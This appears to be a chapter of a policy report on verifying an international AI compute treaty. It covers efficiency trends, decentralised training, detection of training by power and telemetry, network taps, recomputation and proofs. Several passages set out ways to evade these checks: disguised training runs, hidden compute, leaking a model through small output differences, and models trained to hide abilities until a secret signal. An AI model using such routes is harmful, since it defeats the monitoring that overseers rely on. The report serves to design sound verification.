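Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, although better data accounts for part of it. The threefold yearly fall that the MIRI team cites comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked at pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The yearly fall is therefore

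2^(12 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 2.7 times,

and the interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two to six.

Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. They assumed that a model's capability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

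C = k log F + b

k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give about a sixfold reduction a year. But the estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and small errors in k change the result a lot. The full range of estimates runs from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction a year.

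MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. This measure is useful for a treaty because a violator can copy methods that others have already shown to work. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of a model its developer had released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it.

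Critics of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its method gave rates from twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the level of capability. They also thought developers had tuned later models to the benchmarks. One critic still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. MIRI's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

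*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's survey of such estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and suspects that much of the gain came from better data.

Other evidence points to slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.1 a year over that period. Most of the inventions helped little. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger runs. The whole period's progress might have reduced the compute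 needed by a factor of only 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with more than 3,000 at the scale of 2023. If that pattern continues, a cap on training compute would itself slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best scores developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in every area, though a benchmark on which models already score near the maximum would hide some progress.

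Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That figure is unsuitable for adjusting a limit on training, because it tracks the cost of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price for frontier models at five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

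### What the drift does to a treaty's limits

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval, after

t = ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

At threefold a year, that is 4.2 years. The time that 16 H100s need to reproduce the capability shrinks as well. It is about five years now, and after four years of threefold progress it would be

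5 years ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 22 days.

The draft's limits on research should slow this drift, but probably would not stop it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, corresponded with the draft's authors and then assumed that software would still improve by 50 per cent a year under their treaty. The table compares that assumption with the other estimates:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² after | Time on 16 H100s after four years |
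|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Rahman's assumption under research limits | 11.4 years | 1 year |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 years | 3 months |
| 3 times | Ho's 2024 estimate, rounded | 4.2 years | 22 days |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 years | 1.4 days |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2 years | 4 hours |

The estimates of past progress come from years in which developers kept using more compute and learned from one another's new models. A treaty would restrict both, so progress under it might well be slower. Still, under all but the first of these estimates, the treaty's limits would need revising within a few years, and having no quick way to revise them would be a large risk.

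The growing number of chips adds to the problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that pause development while their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheats two years later. Each side then has less time to respond, so deterring the other takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months, or after 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, but the mechanism is a good reason to cap the total number of chips as well as the size of training runs.

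### Training one model at distant sites

In an ordinary large training run, each group of chips processes some of the data, works out how the model's parameters should change, and exchanges results with the other groups before any group starts the next step. *Agora* (2026) explains that a single slow or broken device can stall the run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. The constant exchange also requires very fast connections, so developers prefer to put the chips in one place, where inspectors have a good chance of finding them.

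Low-communication methods relax this requirement. In the best-known one, DiLoCo, each site independently trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps. The sites then send one another only the overall change in their parameters, average the changes, and continue from the shared result. Synchronising every 50 steps cuts traffic about 50-fold. The sites can also compress what they send, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run over the internet that compressed its updates more than 146-fold. Together, these two savings would cut traffic about 7,300-fold.

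Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which made it the largest published DiLoCo-type run when Rahman reviewed the field in May 2026. It matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had already reported pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but parameter count alone does not determine how much compute a run takes. Covenant-72B used less than a hundredth of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, but almost half of what the MIRI draft would allow. Decentralised training is therefore an immediate concern for a treaty with a limit near 10²⁴ FLOP, but a distant one for a treaty that limits only the very largest runs.

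Spreading out a training run wastes some of the compute. In Rahman's model, infrequent synchronisation wastes 2 to 10 per cent and compression about 1 per cent. The largest loss comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data, which can leave 15 to 90 per cent of the compute useful. The shares that remain multiply, so a run that kept 95, 99 and 50 per cent would have the same effect as a run that wasn't spread out and used 47 per cent as much compute. The model relies on experiments with at most 16 copies, and its predictions for bigger runs are uncertain.

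Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only clusters too small to require registration. But training across scattered clusters is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and a good chip register makes those harder to obtain. Rahman recommends combining a register with whistleblower programmes and inspections, and setting the registration threshold by memory as well as speed. In declared data centres, inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a small test in which such limits blocked DiLoCo, a training method that requires little communication between clusters.

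Large companies may split a training run across several sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though it predicts that developers will build larger single sites first. Such a run would not be hard to find, because each site would be enormous. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes these linked data centres from training over ordinary internet connections. Training over ordinary connections is the greater problem for inspectors.

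*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies. Each company would see only a modest job, so they would have to share information to recognise the full run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that within a decade, inspectors could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically if low-communication methods keep scaling. It adds that it is unclear how far these methods can keep up with the frontier.

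### Compute that a training limit can miss

Developers used to get most of a model's ability from pre-training. They now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which they have a model attempt many problems, score each attempt, and adjust the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. This has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models can often give better answers with more compute at run time.

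OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that do not reason. On science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute, but they cost considerably more to run.

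Developers can trade training compute against run-time compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut run-time compute by a factor of ten. If the exchange also works in reverse, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁵ or even 10²⁶ on some tasks by using ten times as much compute for each answer. The training limit would treat the two models very differently even though they could do the same work.

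How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of AI researchers at once, still takes a lot of chips, but getting a few good answers does not. MIRI argues that run-time costs are usually small compared with what a hostile group could spend. A critic replied that the costs do matter for the hardest tasks that are commercially useful today.

The MIRI draft tries to cover later training with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the treaty. That is about 3 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's original training compute. It may still allow a substantial improvement, since the survey by Epoch AI includes an estimate that individual post-training techniques have usually improved models as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times would. There is too little public data to say how much capability 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning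 would add.

Distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), creates another gap. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities while using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Researchers usually count only the student's training compute. The MIRI draft would let people keep running models above its limit, so a developer could use them as teachers for new models below it. Distillation mainly spreads capabilities that already exist, so it is a bigger problem for stopping proliferation than for preventing superintelligence.

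A treaty has to specify whether its FLOP count includes the compute used to generate training examples and to run attempts during reinforcement learning. If it leaves this compute out, developers can move much of their work outside the limit. Including it makes the count harder to check, because generating examples involves much the same computation as answering customers.

### Lower limits, frozen methods and the frontier's need for chips

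MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for caution under this uncertainty. It compares governments to a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead in the fog and ought to brake. MIRI acknowledges that its limit is a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP, with the methods available when the treaty begins, is not enough to train a superintelligence. The parties could lower the limit later, but they have little room to do so. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after 4.2 years the parties would have to ban training above 10²² FLOP and require approval above 10²⁰ to hold capability at the same level. One H100 supplies 10²⁰ FLOP in about three days, so the treaty would then cover the hobbyists whom MIRI set its present threshold to spare.

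MIRI would also allow only algorithms from before the treaty in any run that needs approval, and inspectors would check. This is a sensible way to slow the drift between compute and capability in declared data centres, but it does nothing about a hidden cluster whose owner has found a better algorithm.

Restricting researchers' chips would probably not prevent such discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. The researchers who introduced the transformer ran their experiments on a single machine with eight much older chips. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true effect of a cap might be greater, though researchers with fewer chips would learn to use them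 more carefully. Gundlach and colleagues may also be right that limits on compute slow progress, because an invention can take little compute to discover and still need large runs to show its full value. Even so, a cap on chips could not replace the draft's direct limits on research.

A more optimistic reply is that the best models will still need the most chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows that the compute needed to reach a given score fell rapidly, but the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than efficiency improved. Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. So far, efficiency gains have not removed the advantage of having more chips.

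This is reassuring for a treaty meant to keep rivals roughly level, since a violator with few chips would probably stay behind, but much less so for one meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. If GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the compute needed to match it fell threefold each year, developers could train an equally capable model within the MIRI limit 3.8 years after GPT-5's release. If it fell tenfold each year, they could do so after 1.8 years. Under a halt, the most capable models would stop improving, but the compute needed to match them would keep falling, so smaller and smaller clusters could catch up.

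## Checking what a declared data centre did with its chips

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a data centre, they can estimate how many operations those chips could perform in a year, but they can learn little from that total about what the owner did with the chips. A year of computing on 100,000 H100s could go to one enormous training run, more than a thousand runs at the MIRI draft's limit, or only answering customers' questions. Two training runs with the same FLOP count can also produce very different models, for example if one uses novels as training data and the other uses virology papers.

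*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, lists rules that the United States and China might plausibly agree on. Developers might have to report every model, deploy only models on an approved list, and prevent forbidden uses such as covert influence campaigns. Neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference would provide much evidence of compliance with any of these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (a single passage of data through a model). Baker and colleagues similarly think that, whatever the rules are, much of the work is establishing which models, data and code the owner used, so that inspectors can run the required tests on them.

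Inspectors could check what a data centre did with its chips at several levels of detail. The least detailed methods distinguish training from inference and reveal almost nothing about the model. The most detailed methods involve repeating parts of the owner's computation.

### Capping the traffic between machines

In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model must repeatedly exchange updates to its parameters. During inference, when copies only answer questions, they don't need to communicate with one another. A cap on traffic between machines could therefore block most training without disrupting inference, and inspectors would see only how much data moved.

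Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of changes takes up about 1.34 × 10¹² bytes. If a machine sends and receives one set every ten seconds, its traffic is

2 × 1.34 × 10¹² ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second.

For inference, they assume that each chip produces up to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at two bytes each. A unit of 72 chips then needs to send only

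72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second.

Training therefore needs more than 100,000 times as much traffic.

Their experiment, published in July 2026, used two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Over five minutes, training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images sent more, in bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a cap of 1 megabyte a second, which would prevent the forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

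Another test used DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, with the two machines synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each synchronisation caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which was easy to distinguish from inference traffic.

The experiment supports the principle, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype trivially spoofable because the monitoring software ran on the machines it was monitoring. They used small models and only a basic version of DiLoCo. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of parameters and so has less to exchange. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the cap, so inspectors would have to allow occasional bursts or check each model on a separate server before it entered the cluster.

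A cap between units also does nothing about training inside one. At 40 per cent utilisation, 72 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for post-training, in

10²³ ÷ (72 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 40 days. Smaller units would need longer, but developers often have to link dozens of chips just to run a very large model. A traffic cap is therefore better suited to preventing large pre-training runs than to limiting the training that comes afterwards.

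### Recognising training from power and temperature

Instruments on the chip or its power supply also give different readings during training than during inference. In each training step, the chip passes data through the model, works backwards to calculate how the parameters should change, and then updates them. During inference, it only passes data through the model.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, and taught a classifier to recognise training. Collecting the readings adds no overhead and reveals neither the model nor its data. But the owner controls the software that reports them, so the method needs readings that the owner cannot falsify.

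Inspectors can avoid that problem by using their own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Training was easiest to identify from the parameter update, when the chip's current drops briefly because memory speed limits that step.

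A classifier of this kind may fail when someone disguises training in a way its designers did not foresee. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors record what the permitted work looks like on the owner's chips, then flag anything that does not match.

Probes on every chip would be hard to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham considered a single meter for a whole site in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). A large training run alternates between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, and the researchers tracked it with a technique from sonar. They had no measurements from a real data centre and used simulated ones.

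The table compares the four methods. Researchers designed the disguises themselves, so a government might find better ones.

| Method | Tested on | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own readings | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Current probe with a classifier | One H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or 98% with an extra rule |
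| Current probe compared with permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings |
| Meter for a whole site | Simulated data | At least 96% of five-minute recordings | At least 87% of runs that last a day |

Disguising a training run also slows it down. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the work on whole sites, only one disguise defeated the meter, and in small experiments it needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. A forbidden run would then take about 1.9 to 3.7 times as long on the same chips, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

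False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if one per 8.8 hours were typical, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raised alarms together, as should happen during a large run. One meter for the whole site would be easier to manage. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute recording, it would raise about three false alarms a day, although other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

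Kimpson's method depends on a recording that covers all the permitted work and nothing else. If the inspectors leave out one kind of work entirely, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so they soon notice. But if the owner runs training during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault. The inspectors can test the monitor by running training themselves, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

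*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable as developers use more compute at run time and later training becomes more powerful. A classifier could correctly label most of a reinforcement-learning run as inference, and inspectors would still miss that the developer was training a model.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

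Inspectors could learn much more by reading all the traffic that enters and leaves the data centre, but it contains customers' data and trade secrets. Cankaya's design lets them check the traffic without reading it. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, converts the data into hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from it, and changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. The verifier keeps only the hashes, while the data stays with the owner. This arrangement is called a commitment, because the owner can no longer alter the record without being found out.

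Suppose that a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. In the system that Cankaya describes, the request goes through these steps:

1. The request enters a monitored group of machines through a cable, and the summary leaves through the same cable. The tap cannot tell either of them from the other data passing through.
2. The tap divides the traffic into small groups of packets and computes a hash for each group.
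3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the owner and the verifier receive identical copies. The owner computes the same hashes independently to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The owner stores the original traffic, along with a manifest that links each hash to a particular request or file.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including those that cover the contract.
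6. The owner puts the matching traffic into a sealed environment inside the data centre, with the details needed to repeat the computation.
7. At least three sets of computers in that environment check the traffic against the hashes. The owner trusts one set, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each set then runs the model again on the contract and compares the result with the recorded summary.
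8. The computers check whether the work was really inference, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the customer was using it for something forbidden.
9. If all the computers agree, they release a short verdict. When nothing is wrong, this may contain only the hashes that the verifier had picked.

The process can fail in three ways. If the owner cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match its hash, the owner has failed the check outright. If the second run gives a different summary, the owner may have lied about the model, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers in the sealed environment disagree, they release nothing. The last two failures call for an investigation, whose procedure Cankaya leaves for the parties to negotiate.

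Random checks keep the cost down, because the number needed hardly depends on how much traffic the site handles.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for tapping traffic at the boundary of a data centre. Such a tap cannot detect a secret training run inside, but it makes the results hard to take out, since the owner would have to explain the outgoing data. This works well against someone who wants to move a large model elsewhere, but less well against someone who wants to use it on site. A secretly trained model could do months of research inside the data centre and send out a few pages of conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues accept that the device cannot deal with this alone and that inspectors would also have to account for how the chips' time was used.

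Taps deeper inside the site would help. A tap on the network between the chips and storage would record which data the chips read and which models they saved. A tap between the chips would record the intermediate results they exchange during training. But these links carry far more traffic, so inspectors could probably record only samples of it. The short copper cables that connect chips within a rack are especially hard to tap.

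Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at a data centre's boundary would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01 per cent of the centre's price, and optical taps inside it about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion site, that would be less than $1 million at the boundary and about $20 million to $150 million inside. Nobody has yet equipped a full-sized data centre this way, but if the estimates are roughly right, the price of the taps is unlikely to stop a treaty.

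Inspectors could also test what is in a machine's memory. They would fill all of it with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces and time the replies. A machine that still held a hidden model would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would slow its replies. Cankaya expects the test to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of machines, and hours for their disks. It would interrupt normal service, so inspectors could not run it constantly.

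### Small differences between runs

Re-running a computation can give a slightly different result, even with the same model and the same question. Chips round off each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on factors like the type of chip and how many requests it handles at once. Occasionally, the difference is enough to change a word in the answer.

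Inspectors could accept small differences, but this leaves the owner some room to hide information in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues put that room at about 0.1 bits per token with the best published checks. This sounds negligible, but a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁷ bits a second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The calculation assumes that every chip is busy serving customers and that the owner controls all the answers, so it is a worst case.

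The alternative is to reproduce the computation exactly. Cankaya argues that owners can make this possible by recording five things: the type of chip, the model's exact parameters, how the chips divided the work, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the last changes while the model is in service. The verifier could then rerun the work on identical chips or imitate their rounding in software. Cankaya has demonstrated the software approach on a model with four billion parameters, but has not yet made it efficient. DeepSeek has also released software that makes a large commercial model give repeatable results, reportedly with little loss of speed. Exact recomputation therefore looks achievable, provided the treaty requires owners to keep these records from the start.

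### Checking how a model was trained

Inspectors can also repeat parts of a training run if the developer keeps a training transcript, which records the code, the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and snapshots of the parameters at regular intervals. An inspector picks two consecutive snapshots, repeats the recorded steps from the earlier one, and checks whether the result matches the later one. Scher and Thiergart trace the use of saved snapshots to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. They say that re-running part of a transcript checks the model's design as well as its data and settings. In 2024 they estimated that the approach would be ready in one to five years.

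Researchers have looked for evidence in the finished model that takes fewer resources to gather. For example, a developer can add unusual patterns to the training data and later test whether the model has learned them. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on auditing training, describes such methods as useful for establishing who owns a model or which data went into it, but warns that a developer could depart from the declared procedure without changing the test result. Re-running the training steps is a more direct way to check whether the developer followed that procedure.

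A method from 2023, proof of training data, relies on a language model briefly memorising what it has just seen. Each snapshot of the model should therefore do unusually well on the most recent data in the transcript. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that this can confirm that the developer used the declared data but is poor at detecting undeclared data. The undeclared data may be what matters for a treaty, because a developer could declare a harmless collection of web pages and also train on a small set of dangerous biology texts without declaring them.

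Liu and Sharma's own method records every update. Before and after each one, the system computes a compact fingerprint of the model's parameters. It signs the two fingerprints with a hash of the data, then links the record to the previous one, so that nobody can insert or remove an update without breaking the chain. A verifier repeats a random selection of updates to check that each has the declared effect. The fingerprints leave out most of the information about the parameters, but Liu and Sharma prove that a change that leaves a fingerprint intact has to alter many parameters at once, which makes it easier to detect when the verifier repeats the update.

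Tests of the system used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the system made training take up to 19 per cent longer and use up to 11 per cent more memory. A verifier can use the system's records to check whether particular data went into the model, although some of these checks require access to the training data.

DeepSeek-R1 is more than 300 times as large as the biggest of these models, so the overhead for frontier models is uncertain. Liu and Sharma designed the system to help scientists trust one another's results. It assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records, and their practical version protects this program by making its code hard to understand. That protection may be enough for a public ranking of research models, but a government could put far more effort into breaking it.

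### What mathematical proofs cost

Checking a computation by repeating it requires a sealed environment that both sides trust with secret data. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement. It is cryptographic evidence that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing about the secret inputs beyond what the result already implies. The owner could prove that an approved model produced a certain answer without showing anyone the model's parameters.

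For inference, this is becoming realistic. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a hundred chips, or 0.05 per cent of a site with 200,000, could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If those proofs covered a random sample of answers and all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of the day's answers had false records.

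Proof time increases with model size, but less than proportionally. On zkLLM's results, a model 100 times as large would take about ten times as long per proof. The rounding problem also applies here, because these proofs work with whole numbers while AI chips use decimals. The proof can show that an answer is very close to what the model should have produced, but proving an exact match remains unsolved.

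Training is much harder to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a training run lasts a long time, often involves randomness, and makes each step depend on the previous ones. Existing systems are prototypes. Liu and Sharma cite one that needs just under a second to prove an update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one update of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would take up to

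671 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ ≈ 67,000 seconds,

or nearly 19 hours. Better methods and more hardware would reduce this, and a verifier could ask for proofs of only a few updates. Even so, a treaty that had to take effect soon would need to rely on re-running samples.

### Six layers of evidence

A valid transcript shows how a declared model came about, but the owner could have trained a second model on the remaining chips. Inspectors therefore have to combine evidence about the declared work with evidence that there was no other. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide that assurance by itself:

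| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip ran | States must trust the chip and its suppliers |
| Network taps | Records of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | A physical total to compare with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; checking needs separate trusted computers |
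| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Information from spying and hacking | Other states may be unable to check it |

The layers reinforce one another because a violator has to defeat all of them. An owner who passed off a training run as inference would need false records that matched the power readings and held up when inspectors re-ran the recorded computations. The engineers involved would also have to keep quiet.

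Power readings alone are a weak constraint on the amount of hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express a chip's power use as

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the power used by everything else, such as cooling. Inspectors can measure only the total power, P. Because the owner influences both r and P₀, the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little. In tests on A100 chips, inspectors relying on the reading could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 per cent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The researchers also found a way to hide at least 41 per cent.

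The limit fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors could re-run the declared work and the treaty imposed the strictest conditions on how the chips operated. Combining the two kinds of evidence brought a large improvement that neither could achieve alone, but it may still not be enough. On a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 per cent would equal the full output of 5,900 chips, which at peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. The accounting would have to be far more precise to enforce the MIRI draft's limit at a large site, though it could already be useful for a treaty that restricted only much larger runs.

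The six layers are also not fully independent. Network taps and power sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse the evidence, and on guards or seals to stop the owner from tampering with the equipment, so one security breach could weaken both. The three layers that rely on people do not share this problem. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

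### Judging purpose and hidden abilities

If every check succeeded, inspectors would know which model had answered each request they sampled, and perhaps what data it was trained on. They would still have to judge what each answer was for. A question about how a virus enters human cells might come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and the computation would be the same.

Checking a model against an approved list is mechanical, but Cankaya acknowledges that judging forbidden use calls for interpretation. A language model inside the sealed environment could read the sampled requests and release only a verdict. In one demonstration, the researchers Hausenloy and Li had Claude, Anthropic's model, read a record of power and memory use and decide whether the chips had been used for training. Judging what a customer intended is harder, and someone who knew that an AI would inspect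 the request could word it to mislead. An AI inspector might still deter large-scale misuse, since it would only have to recognise some of the many requests involved. It would be much less reliable against a few carefully worded ones.

Undisclosed abilities are a similar problem. Inspectors can repeat a safety test and confirm that the declared model got the reported score, but a low score does not prove that the model lacks the ability being tested. The test may have been poor, or the developer may have trained the model to reveal the ability only in response to a secret signal. Cankaya lists detecting such hidden behaviour as an open research question. A full training transcript would help only if inspectors recognised the data that taught the model the hidden ability. Baker and colleagues describe detecting deceptive data and code as an unsolved problem.

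They also distinguish complying with a technical rule from being safe. A model could stay below the FLOP limit and pass every required test but still be dangerous if the drafters had chosen the wrong limit or tests. Monitoring the data centre would not reveal that mistake.

Inspectors could re-examine stored traffic years later with better software, because the hashes would reveal any changes to the records. A violator would not know what that software might recognise, which could discourage a government that fears later exposure. But later detection could not prevent damage a model had already done, so a treaty against the most dangerous systems would still need checks that work before anyone uses those systems.

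## Judging whether verification hardware is ready and can be trusted

Suppose American inspectors want to record what a Chinese data centre is doing. China would worry that a device supplied by the United States also copies secrets, while the United States would worry that a device supplied by China will show compliance whatever happens inside. Buying from a third country does not solve the problem, because either government might have tampered with the device at the factory. A treaty needs equipment that one rival can trust and that does not expose the other's secrets, and chipmakers have not had to design for this.

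### What AI chips can already prove

Some engineers would have the AI chips themselves supply the evidence, using four kinds of feature:

- Attestation identifies a chip and its software. The maker stores a secret key in the chip, the chip signs a report with it, and anyone can check the signature.
- Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip can also attest which code is running there.
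- Usage limits would make a chip refuse certain work, such as joining a cluster above a set size.
- Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened or replaced the equipment. Examples are seals, cameras and circuits that identify a chip by tiny irregularities from its manufacture.

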